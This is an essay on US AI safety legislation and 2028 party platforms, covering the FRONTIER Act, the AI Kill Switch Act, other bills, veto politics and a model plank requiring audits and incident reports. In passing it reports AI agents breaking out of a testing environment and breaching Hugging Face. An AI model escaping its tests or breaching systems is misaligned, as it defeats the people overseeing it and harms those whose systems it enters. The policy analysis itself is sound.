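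The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding a present or impending catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, but the secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding. No state frontier law gives officials this power.

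Breaking an emergency order could cost a developer $10 million a day. Most other violations could cost $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. The highest fine in the state frontier laws is $3 million.

In return, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the summary from Trahan's office names three existing laws as targets, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, said the June draft behind the bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The LessWrong post noted that the bill also dropped the draft's industry-wide whistleblower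 protections, so an employee could be fired for reporting a danger to the government.

The Republican sponsors make the usual case for one national rulebook but also express concern about accidents. Obernolte wanted to give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Erin Houchin of Indiana said that "innovation and guardrails are not opposites" and cited that week's news that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment.

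### Trahan's stronger version

Since the midterms, Trahan has been rewriting the bill. She said the original requirements "once felt like the best we could hope for in a Republican-controlled Congress". She now wants evaluators to have embedded access to the largest AI companies, and developers to report near misses as well as incidents. Developers would also face disclosure and audit rules on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones with little human involvement.

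The biggest change is to the power to halt a model. Under the July bill, the commerce secretary must first find that a catastrophic risk is present or impending. Trahan's plan would let officials order specific fixes or a pause whenever a developer failed to mitigate catastrophic risk adequately. Officials could act much earlier, but they would also have more room to misjudge a model or punish a company they disliked.

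Trahan would also keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one. She published a summary of this version on November 19, but the bill text was still unpublished a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues.

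### Other bills

| Proposal | Main duty | Enforcement | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut a system down; report incidents within 15 days | Shutdown orders; up to $20 million a day for defying one | Lieu (D), Moran (R) |
| American AI Security Act | Give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model before release | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) |
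| Cantwell's principles | Meet safety standards, pass an audit before release, report incidents | Enforceable standards, but no bill yet | Cantwell (D) |
| CLAIM Act draft | Answer for harm an AI system causes | Lawsuits | Trahan (D) |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause advanced development | A ban on releasing superintelligence; a new federal agency | Sanders (I), Casar (D) |

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face. Yet the bill might not cover a similar breach. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before January 3, when every unfinished bill expires. House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post, so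 he will be well placed to reintroduce it if it expires. He would reject any bill that barred states from setting stricter requirements than the federal standards.

The American AI Security Act would make something like Trump's voluntary review mandatory. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could take 30 more. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release its model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This would protect companies from indefinite delays, but an administration that opposed the reviews could defeat the law by letting the deadline pass.

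Maria Cantwell of Washington is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Her six principles include enforceable standards from NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to National Law Review. Reportable incidents would include loss of control over AI agents and unsafe recursive self-improvement. The plan's effect on state laws will depend on the bill.

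In February 2026 she had sponsored a much milder bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, with the Republican Todd Young. It would give the government's AI testing office a basis in law and have it develop voluntary standards, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Young's support for that bill doesn't show that he would vote for compulsory audits.

The CLAIM Act would let people sue a developer when its AI system does something that would be unlawful if a person did it. It would not override state law. In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have a similar bill on harm from AI agents. Holding developers liable requires no new regulator, but the damage from the largest catastrophes could exceed any company's assets.

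A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates an agency to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to accelerate AI research and to enter secured systems without authorization, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Some existing systems arguably do both, so the scope of the bill's ban on superintelligence would depend heavily on how many criteria a system had to meet. Ro Khanna, who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024, is now a cosponsor and plans a separate bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place.

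### Four ways past a veto

Trump could sign a bill. *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that he said before the election he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, but said on November 20 that he might work with Democrats on health care. The accord he signed in September also leaves open the possibility that its audits will one day become law. But the strongest incentive in the July FRONTIER Act is preemption, which his administration has sought since 2025. Trahan's revision would remove most of that preemption and give the government more power over developers, so Trump has much less reason to sign it and Senate Republicans have less reason to support it.

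Congress could instead attach AI rules to a must-pass bill, as it did with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. In November 2026, leaders of both parties in the House supported adding limits on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill. From January, Democratic chairs will have more influence over what goes into such bills. The bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can threaten to veto the whole package. An attached rule therefore has to be acceptable enough that neither side would block military pay to stop it.

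Congress looks unlikely to override a veto of a strict AI safety bill. Eleven Republican senators would have to defy their own president on an issue that few voters rank first. Hawley has sponsored compulsory testing and could be one of them, but ten more would be needed.

Oversight requires neither Republican votes nor Trump's signature. Democratic chairs will be able to call executives to testify and issue legally binding subpoenas for internal documents. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review, but the companies can ignore that request.

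Hearings could reveal how often models escape their controls and what companies did about it, and that evidence might win votes for a law. But hearings cannot make a developer run new tests, and they could drift towards subjects that attract more television coverage.

### An early law, or gridlock?

After the midterms, Hashim forecast that a strong law on AI would pass early. For that, Democrats would have to agree on a bill quickly and win over at least four Republican senators, and Trump would have to decide that a veto would hurt him more than the law would. All of this is conceivable after such a heavy defeat. The new House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members from both parties, could also help.

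National Law Review considers gridlock a real possibility because of the veto, the filibuster, the approaching 2028 presidential race, and disagreement among Democrats. Some Democrats want NIST standards, while others want AI firms to hold a federal charter, as banks do. It considers bills on chip exports and children's online safety more likely to pass. Its forecast assumes that no major AI incident occurs, and it says a poor Republican result in the midterms could lead Trump and his party to reconsider.

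Congress seems unlikely to pass a law as strong as Trahan's revision in 2027. House Democrats planned their first 100 days around living costs and oversight, and some incoming committee leaders are already resisting a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. A moderate law is more plausible, especially one that gives Trump some preemption. Another breach like the one at Hugging Face could change this within days, though Congress might then pass whichever bill was ready, even if it was badly suited to the incident.

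### Two laws after 2028

Suppose Congress passed one of two laws in July 2027. The moderate law requires safety frameworks, annual audits and incident reports, and overrides state rules on the same subjects. It passes the Senate 80 to 20, and Trump signs it. The strong law is Trahan's revision. It gets exactly 60 votes, four of them Republican, as part of a defence act that Trump reluctantly signs.

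Suppose Republicans win the White House and both chambers in 2028. To control Congress, they would need to gain about 43 House seats and six Senate seats, with the vice president breaking ties. Even with 52 senators, they would need eight Democrats to end a filibuster against repeal, so the text of either law would probably survive. The moderate law would be a little safer because many Republicans would have to reverse their own votes to repeal it, but research on how long laws last gives only mixed support for relying on that.

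The law's effect would be easier to weaken. In the July bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce appointed by the commerce secretary writes the rules and licenses the verifiers, so an appointee of the Trump administration would write the first rules. A later appointee could license lenient verifiers or raise the thresholds so that fewer companies had to comply. The bill lets regulators raise the thresholds but not lower them. But it requires them to keep covering developers whose work poses catastrophic risk, so an extreme change would invite a lawsuit. Congress could also underfund the office without repealing the law.

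The power to pause a model would be especially fragile, because a commerce secretary who disliked it could never use it. An administration could also misuse it. Franzen describes how the Pentagon tried to exclude Anthropic as a supplier after the company restricted military uses of its models. An administration willing to do that might pause a model made by a favoured company's rival, although the rival could challenge the order in court.

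Audits and incident reports are better protected. Under the July bill, state attorneys general can opt in to receive reports and seek the penalties of $1 million a day. Keeping this provision might do more for the law's survival than another twenty Republican votes, because California could then enforce the federal audit rule even if the federal government stopped doing so.

The two laws differ most in what would remain if federal enforcement collapsed. The strong law would leave SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in force wherever they were stricter than the federal rules. Under the moderate law, the federal government could fail to enforce its own rules while preventing states from replacing them, and supporters of AI safety would need 60 Senate votes to lift the preemption.

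The strong law would therefore probably leave more in place after a hostile administration, but it is much less likely to pass. One possible compromise is to preempt state rules for only three years, as the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have done. If the moderate law had the same limit, states could act again in July 2030, eighteen months into the next president's term. Companies would have less certainty, but the federal government would have a reason to keep its own rules working.

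The signing date would also affect which administration carries out the law. The July bill gives officials 180 days to write the main rules and gives developers a year to publish frameworks and arrange audits. If Trump signed it in July 2027, developers would have their first auditors about six months before he left office. If he signed it in December 2028, his successor's appointees would write most of the rules.

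## Should supporters of AI safety seek one party's platform or both?

Supporters of AI safety would probably do best to seek a plank from each party, asking both for the same rule but offering each party reasons suited to it. Democrats seem likely to adopt something on AI in 2028 regardless, so supporters would mostly be trying to influence the wording. Republicans may adopt nothing useful unless people they trust persuade their next nominee. Some advocates would rather make AI safety a Democratic cause, and others want to keep it strictly bipartisan.

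### Making it a Democratic cause

Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy, who founded Tomorrow Together, want to make AI a Democratic issue. Flaherty said that AI was "a jump ball" when the election cycle began but that Trump has since given Democrats the lead, according to ABC News. *The AI factions* (Gage 2026) calls Tomorrow Together and its ally Guardrails Alliance "AI Populists", who want to make the AI industry's money a political liability and Democrats the party that stands up to the industry.

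Writers on the left had called for something similar before the midterms. Heer (2025), in *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight*, accused the party's leaders of letting money guide their position on AI. Common Dreams' *Will Democrats Finally Get Real About AI?* (2026) criticized Democrats for repeatedly offering commissions and studies when the public wanted clear rules.

The argument for a Democratic cause has four steps:

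1. Most voters want AI regulated and trust Democrats more to do it.
2. Democrats can therefore win elections on the issue, perhaps including the presidency in 2028.
3. A majority that campaigned for a strong law will pass one, without weakening it to please Republicans.
4. Republicans will then find the law hard to repeal.

Most voters want AI regulation, but the Democrats' advantage on the issue is less certain. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) cites a September YouGov poll in which likely voters trusted Democrats more on AI. In the Associated Press poll reported in October, however, few Americans thought either party had an advantage. David Shor, a Democratic data analyst, told a party conference in Denver in November that AI is the rare issue on which voters of both parties embrace regulation. This shared support helps a Democrat who wants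 to campaign on regulation, but it is also a reason not to tie the issue to one party.

Winning on AI in 2028 may be harder than it looked in November. The Free Press' *Welcome to the 2028 Democratic Primary* (2026) reported that early speakers in Denver credited the Democrats' midterm victory mainly to Trump's incompetence and to "Republicans staying home". Don Scott, the speaker of Virginia's lower house, warned that "voters will lend you a majority because they're mad at the other guy".

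The third step is the weakest. Democrats will still need some Republican votes to end a filibuster, and those will be harder to get if Republicans see AI safety as an issue Democrats use to attack them. A defender could reply that Republican leaders already oppose compulsory rules, so Democrats have little goodwill to lose, and that a senator who fears losing a seat may be easier to persuade than one Democrats have treated politely.

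Whether that reply works depends on why voters divide by party. Saunders sets out two accounts in *AIPolitics 18*. If party leaders decide which party an issue belongs to and voters follow, Democrats could turn Republican voters against safety tests by claiming the issue. If voters divide according to beliefs they already hold, claiming it would do less damage.

It is also unclear which AI policies Democrats would adopt. In Gage's summary, AI Populists believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. A party could act on that belief by taxing AI companies or breaking them up, and still leave frontier models untested.

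### Keeping it bipartisan

One argument for bipartisanship is that power alternates, so officials from both parties will eventually run any safety programme that lasts. The research on party cues also suggests that one party's enthusiasm can provoke the other into opposing a policy it might have tolerated. Advocates should therefore avoid tying AI safety to either party.

*Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, warns that if one party became completely opposed to safety measures, there would be little long-term hope of averting AI's dangers. It was written when neither major party had a clear stance.

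*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a post on LessWrong, describes AI safety as "starting to be seen as kind of left-coded" and proposes three rules. Safety organisations should take no position on other issues, and should endorse nobody except perhaps over AI safety. People in public-facing roles should keep their other causes to themselves. The movement should cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

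These rules take little effort to follow, but not everyone can follow them comfortably. One commenter on the same post replied that the movement should be warier of power and so "should shift toward the left". Somebody who thinks concentrated corporate power is a large part of the danger would have to leave out some of their argument to stay neutral.

Another reason for bipartisanship is that a one-party backlash might produce a bad law. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, said in the interview *The Political Economy of AI* that Democrats could easily blame mass job losses or a serious AI accident on Trump's light-touch approach to AI. He expected the shift back to come "with very restrictive policy". A restrictive law can still miss the most dangerous models, and if it burdened harmless uses of AI, many businesses would have a reason to seek its repeal.

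Advocates don't control whether an issue becomes partisan. They could follow all three rules and Trump could still call the danger a hoax. Public First has spent the most on a bipartisan strategy, with separate super PACs for Democrats and Republicans, because it thinks "both parties have to own the issue", in Gage's summary. Its Democrats won in November, but most of its Republicans lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska an exception. The national swing explains much of this result, but advocates still have fewer Republican allies in Congress. Representative Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania had lost his seat earlier in the month when he said on television that "there absolutely has to be guardrails", according to CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*.

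Winning broad agreement can also mean giving up specifics. In November the National Governors Association published principles that urge governments to "Advance innovation AND protect the public", a goal almost anyone could endorse. *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026), in the conservative outlet Townhall, mocked the governors for seeking a say in regulating something they admitted they didn't understand.

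But bipartisan proposals can be substantive. A social media post that Townhall reproduced says the governors' AI council also wants independent evaluations or audits of frontier models, and reports of serious safety incidents. Two Democrats, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina, lead the council with two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah. The FRONTIER Act, which includes a power to suspend a model, also had sponsors from both parties.

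### Making a separate case to each party

A third group of advocates would work inside each party separately. They note that politicians listen to people who share their values. Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the technology company AE Studio, thinks that most effective altruists "simply cannot model the mind of a Republican". He asks left-leaning advocates to consider whether Democrats would support AI safety if it also meant banning gay marriage. He argues that the few right-of-centre advocates plan better because they have had to understand both sides.

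In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a similar shortage of people. When Anthropic decided to spend money on politics, only a few established groups were run by credible political operatives. He thinks the movement's lack of breadth has left it overcommitted to one political bet.

One rule can serve different aims, just as a seat-belt law can save lives and reduce hospital bills. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran both sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. A Democrat can defend it as a check on powerful companies, and a Republican can defend it as a way to stop American systems from failing at a critical moment.

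Supporters of AI safety have openings in the Republican coalition too. In *The Devil You Know*, Leicht argues that David Sacks could dismiss frontier risks because the people worried about them were mostly outside the coalition. If he had also dismissed worries about jobs and mental health, powerful Republican lawmakers would have begun to scrutinise the industry's influence on Trump. A conservative who already has standing on those subjects could therefore raise frontier safety at less risk than a Democratic-leaning think tank.

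Doug Fiefia's career in Utah shows both the promise and the limits of this approach. Four months after the White House helped kill his frontier AI bill, he challenged a sitting Republican state senator and won the primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, Broadband Breakfast reported. There is no evidence that AI decided the race, but defying the White House clearly didn't end his career.

The best objection to giving each party different arguments is that people notice. On the front page of his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, Leicht warns that "transparent political opportunism can hurt frontier AI policy on both sides of the aisle". A Republican senator who hears that audits will help beat China, then learns that the same group told Democrats audits will humble billionaires, may decide that the group would say anything. The arguments could also produce different laws, since a bill written only to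 keep China out of American models might ignore accidents.

Advocates can answer much of this objection by agreeing on the rule they want before they argue for it. Conservatives and progressives should each make the case they believe, but both should ask for the same duty. It would also help if advocates told neither party anything they would be embarrassed for the other to read.

Working inside both parties is therefore the best of the three strategies, mainly because it depends least on who wins. If Republicans become more opposed to safety rules, the work done with Democrats still stands. If Democrats lose in 2028, advocates will have contacts in the new administration. It is also the most expensive strategy, and it needs conservatives, whom the movement has been slow to recruit.

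Much of this work has to happen early. *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, another forum post, predicts that every general-election candidate will sound cautious about AI, so the real choice will come in the primaries. It urges supporters to find or convince candidates by the end of 2027. Advocates who wait for the platform drafting hearings will probably also be too late, because the nominee has so much influence over the text.

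A few people would bypass both parties. *The Case for a Pro-AI-Safety Political Party in the US* proposes a new centrist party, but such a party would find it very hard to win seats because candidates in American elections generally have to finish first.

### The contest over the Democratic platform

Several groups are already competing to shape what Democrats say about AI in 2028. In November, Tomorrow Together announced a research programme, with an initial $1.1 million, on how to talk to voters about AI. Maddie Kriger, the group's chief program officer, told the Associated Press that it also wanted to be ready for "more and worse AI incidents". Such research can help candidates choose their words, but not decide what tests a developer should have to run.

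In July, former Obama and Biden officials launched a rival project, the American Innovation Policy Forum, to define a centre-left position on AI, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). The forum planned listening sessions around the country. Third Way has more than a hundred people working on a "policy menu" for 2028 candidates and has announced a $15 million campaign against the progressive left, according to Axios' *The Democratic establishment's ideas deficit* (2026).

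Third Way's *An AI Agenda for a New Era* calls regulating AI in order to slow it down "a fool's errand." But Third Way also supports mandatory vetting, so a moderate candidate can reject a pause and still promise compulsory tests.

Progressives disagree about whether AI is worth having. *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI* (Jackson, 2026) reports from the movement's largest annual conference that some treat AI's risks as matters of governance and distribution, while others consider the technology inherently extractive. Those who want a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control could easily support audits, but those who think AI is irredeemable have less reason to care how well a company tests it.

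Their proposals also differ. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have called for a national moratorium on building data centers until strong regulations are in place. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, which mentions their proposal, calls both near-zero regulation and "a draconian pause" politically unsustainable. Elizabeth Warren proposed taxing AI companies and data centers, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026). Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026), which covers the national convention of the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, found that union leaders want significant regulation but that unions also see work for their members in building data centers.

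Whether a Democrat is progressive or moderate can be a poor predictor of support for frontier safety. In January 2026, advocacy groups complained that the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI had deep ties to Big Tech, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). Co-chair Lieu later sponsored the bill allowing shutdown orders, and co-chair Josh Gottheimer sponsored the one requiring government review before release.

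The possible candidates are talking about AI much more, but not very precisely. Mills and Curi report on a study that found 21 Democrats' mentions of technology on X nearly quadrupled during 2026. In press releases, the most common technology subjects were data centers and phone bans in schools. The study was commissioned by Reset Tech, which campaigns for technology regulation, but the finding about press releases does little to help its case. In August Axios asked nearly 20 possible candidates whether they backed Sanders's call for AI chiefs to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that only one answered directly.

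Democrats in Congress had been similarly vague. In May an Axios columnist asked Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts what the party would do differently on AI if it controlled Congress, "even just something small", and he said it would hold hearings.

### The Republicans after Trump

Shribman (2026) points out in *First, Parties Must Choose Direction* that Trump cannot run again and that both parties will have open nominations for the first time in a dozen years. Matthew Continetti, a historian of American conservatism, told him to expect an argument over "what kind of Trumpism emerges". That argument will probably include AI.

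Vice President JD Vance has the most complicated position. In a speech around the start of December, he warned that robots could turn Americans into wage slaves in their own country and that technology executives could gain enormous power over what people read, according to Reuters' *L'audition de Jensen Huang donne un premier aperçu d'un enjeu pour 2028*. But rich Silicon Valley investors helped his career, and he played a leading part in restoring Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive after a scandal. Stokel-Walker says Vance is wary of unchecked corporate power but wants to give the same companies considerable freedom. An advocate could present an independent audit to him as a check on that power, but would have to show that it didn't keep new companies out.

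Secretary of State Marco Rubio is committed to winning the AI race. That goal doesn't specify a method, though he could hardly attack the administration's voluntary approach while serving in it. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has broken with Trump more openly, and Reuters reports that he wants stronger consumer protection and limits on data centers. He has also been among the most vocal Republicans on state regulation. A DeSantis platform might protect state AI laws, including California's, without including any federal safety tests.

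Moran, a congressman from Texas, comes closest to making a Republican case for frontier safety. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, calls him "arguably the most proactive Republican House member on AI safety and transparency". He is hiring a fellow to work only on AI, apparently the first time a House member has recruited one directly. In December 2026 he published *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely* in Transformer. The title combines Trump's main goal, winning the race, with safety, which Vance dismissed in Paris. Moran also supports a kill switch law, which suggests that he is serious about safety as well as winning.

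Trahan, who wrote the Democratic essay in the same series, argued that the next president will inherit whatever Congress builds or fails to build before then. She also called for turning an "emerging bipartisan consensus on catastrophic risk" into law, so even an essay addressed to Democrats relied partly on Republican agreement.

Leicht points out in *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* that conservatives mean different things by "winning" the AI race. Limits on chip exports may help the United States keep control over who has the best models, but they may also reduce American companies' sales. A plank that promised to win the race safely could support either limiting exports or allowing them.

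Other Republicans show that the party's usual language leaves room for AI safety policy. In *Trump sees the China threat*, Babin (2026) wants "smart policy, not government control", and the House science committee, which he chairs, backed the bill on the government's AI testing office. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio said America can win only with "one unified view of how we're going to put the guardrails up", according to WCBM's *At Townhall Live, Lawmakers Say Trump’s Federal AI Framework Is Critical*. He was arguing against a patchwork of state laws, but an advocate could reasonably ask him what the guardrails should be.

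| Possible candidate | Position so far | What it would require of a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gavin Newsom (D) | Vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Pause data center construction until strong regulations exist | No tests by itself |
| Ro Khanna (D) | Prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist | Stop some development |
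| Wes Moore (D) | Co-leads the governors' call for evaluations or audits | Accept outside scrutiny and report incidents, if Congress agreed |
| JD Vance (R) | Resist excessive regulation, protect workers, distrust large companies | Nothing by itself |
| Marco Rubio (R) | Win the AI race | Nothing by itself |
| Ron DeSantis (R) | Protect consumers, limit data centers, let states regulate | Depends on the state |

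### OpenAI's questions for candidates

The day after the midterms, OpenAI published its own agenda for 2028. In *Special Edition*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, set five questions for candidates, beginning with how they would keep AI safe and people in control. Lehane wants a "third path" between people who would let AI advance "without speed limits" and people who would leave control to "a self-appointed elite".

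OpenAI has a stake in the answers. A law strong enough to stop a dangerous release could stop one of OpenAI's own, and the company's president was among the largest donors to Leading the Future. Lehane also relies on his own polling, which he says shows that 66% of voters support continued AI development, including 53% who want stronger safeguards, while 24% favour a pause. The figures are hard to judge without the wording of the questions, but even by his numbers, 77% want either stronger safeguards or a pause.

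His safety question is a good one for any candidate. He begins his answer by arguing that AI has no soul or feelings, and reports that 81% of voters agree that it has no soul. That has little to do with whether a model will break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Candidates could ask OpenAI in return which safety duties it would accept by law.

### What a useful plank would contain

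A useful plank makes a commitment specific enough that people can later agree on whether the party kept it. It names an instrument, such as an audit or an incident report, because "safe" can mean almost anything. It also calls for a duty that doesn't depend on one president, which in practice means a statute with more than one enforcer. Naming the duty is better than naming the office, since a new administration can rename an office, as Trump's did with the AI Safety Institute.

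Here is a vague plank, invented for illustration:

> We will lead the world in artificial intelligence while making sure that powerful AI systems are safe, secure and worthy of the public's trust.

Here is a specific one, also invented:

> If voters give us a majority in Congress, we will bring a bill to a vote in both chambers by July 1, 2029. It will require any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to have an independent auditor test the model for catastrophic risks before release, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Federal officials and state attorneys general will be able to enforce it. Until such a law is in force, our members will vote against any bill that overrides state safety laws.

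| What a voter might want to know | With the vague plank | With the specific plank |
|---|---|---|
| Did the party try? | A speech or task force could count | Congressional records show whether the bill came to a vote, and who supported it |
| Does the law match the promise? | Nobody can say | Compare its threshold, audit and deadline with the plank |
| Are companies complying? | No agreed measure | Check whether each covered model had an audit before release |
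| Did the duty survive a new president? | No duty to look for | Check whether the law is in force and whether anyone still enforces it |
| What did the party do if it lost? | Nothing to check | Look up its votes on overriding state laws |

The specific plank promises a vote rather than a law because a majority party can't guarantee the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate. Opponents might block the final vote there, but the vote on ending debate would put every senator on record. One weakness of the plank is that a computing threshold could miss a dangerous model trained with less computation. Another is that 72 hours may be too long after a serious breach. A party that didn't want to keep the promise could also write a weak definition of "catastrophic risks" into the bill.

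Party leaders will prefer a vaguer plank, since voters punish a broken promise more when it was precise. Advocates should therefore decide in advance what they can give up. They can compromise on the threshold and the exact deadline, but without the audit or the second enforcer, the plank would do much less to protect the policy from a hostile administration.

Both parties could adopt nearly the same text. Democrats might introduce it with a sentence about making powerful companies answer to the public, and Republicans with one about keeping American AI ahead of China's and under American control. Republicans who want one national rulebook could accept the text's last sentence, because it opposes overriding state laws only until a federal duty is in force. Many Democrats would want to protect stricter state laws permanently. If the parties disagreed about that sentence but adopted the rest,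 voters could still hold both parties to the audit.
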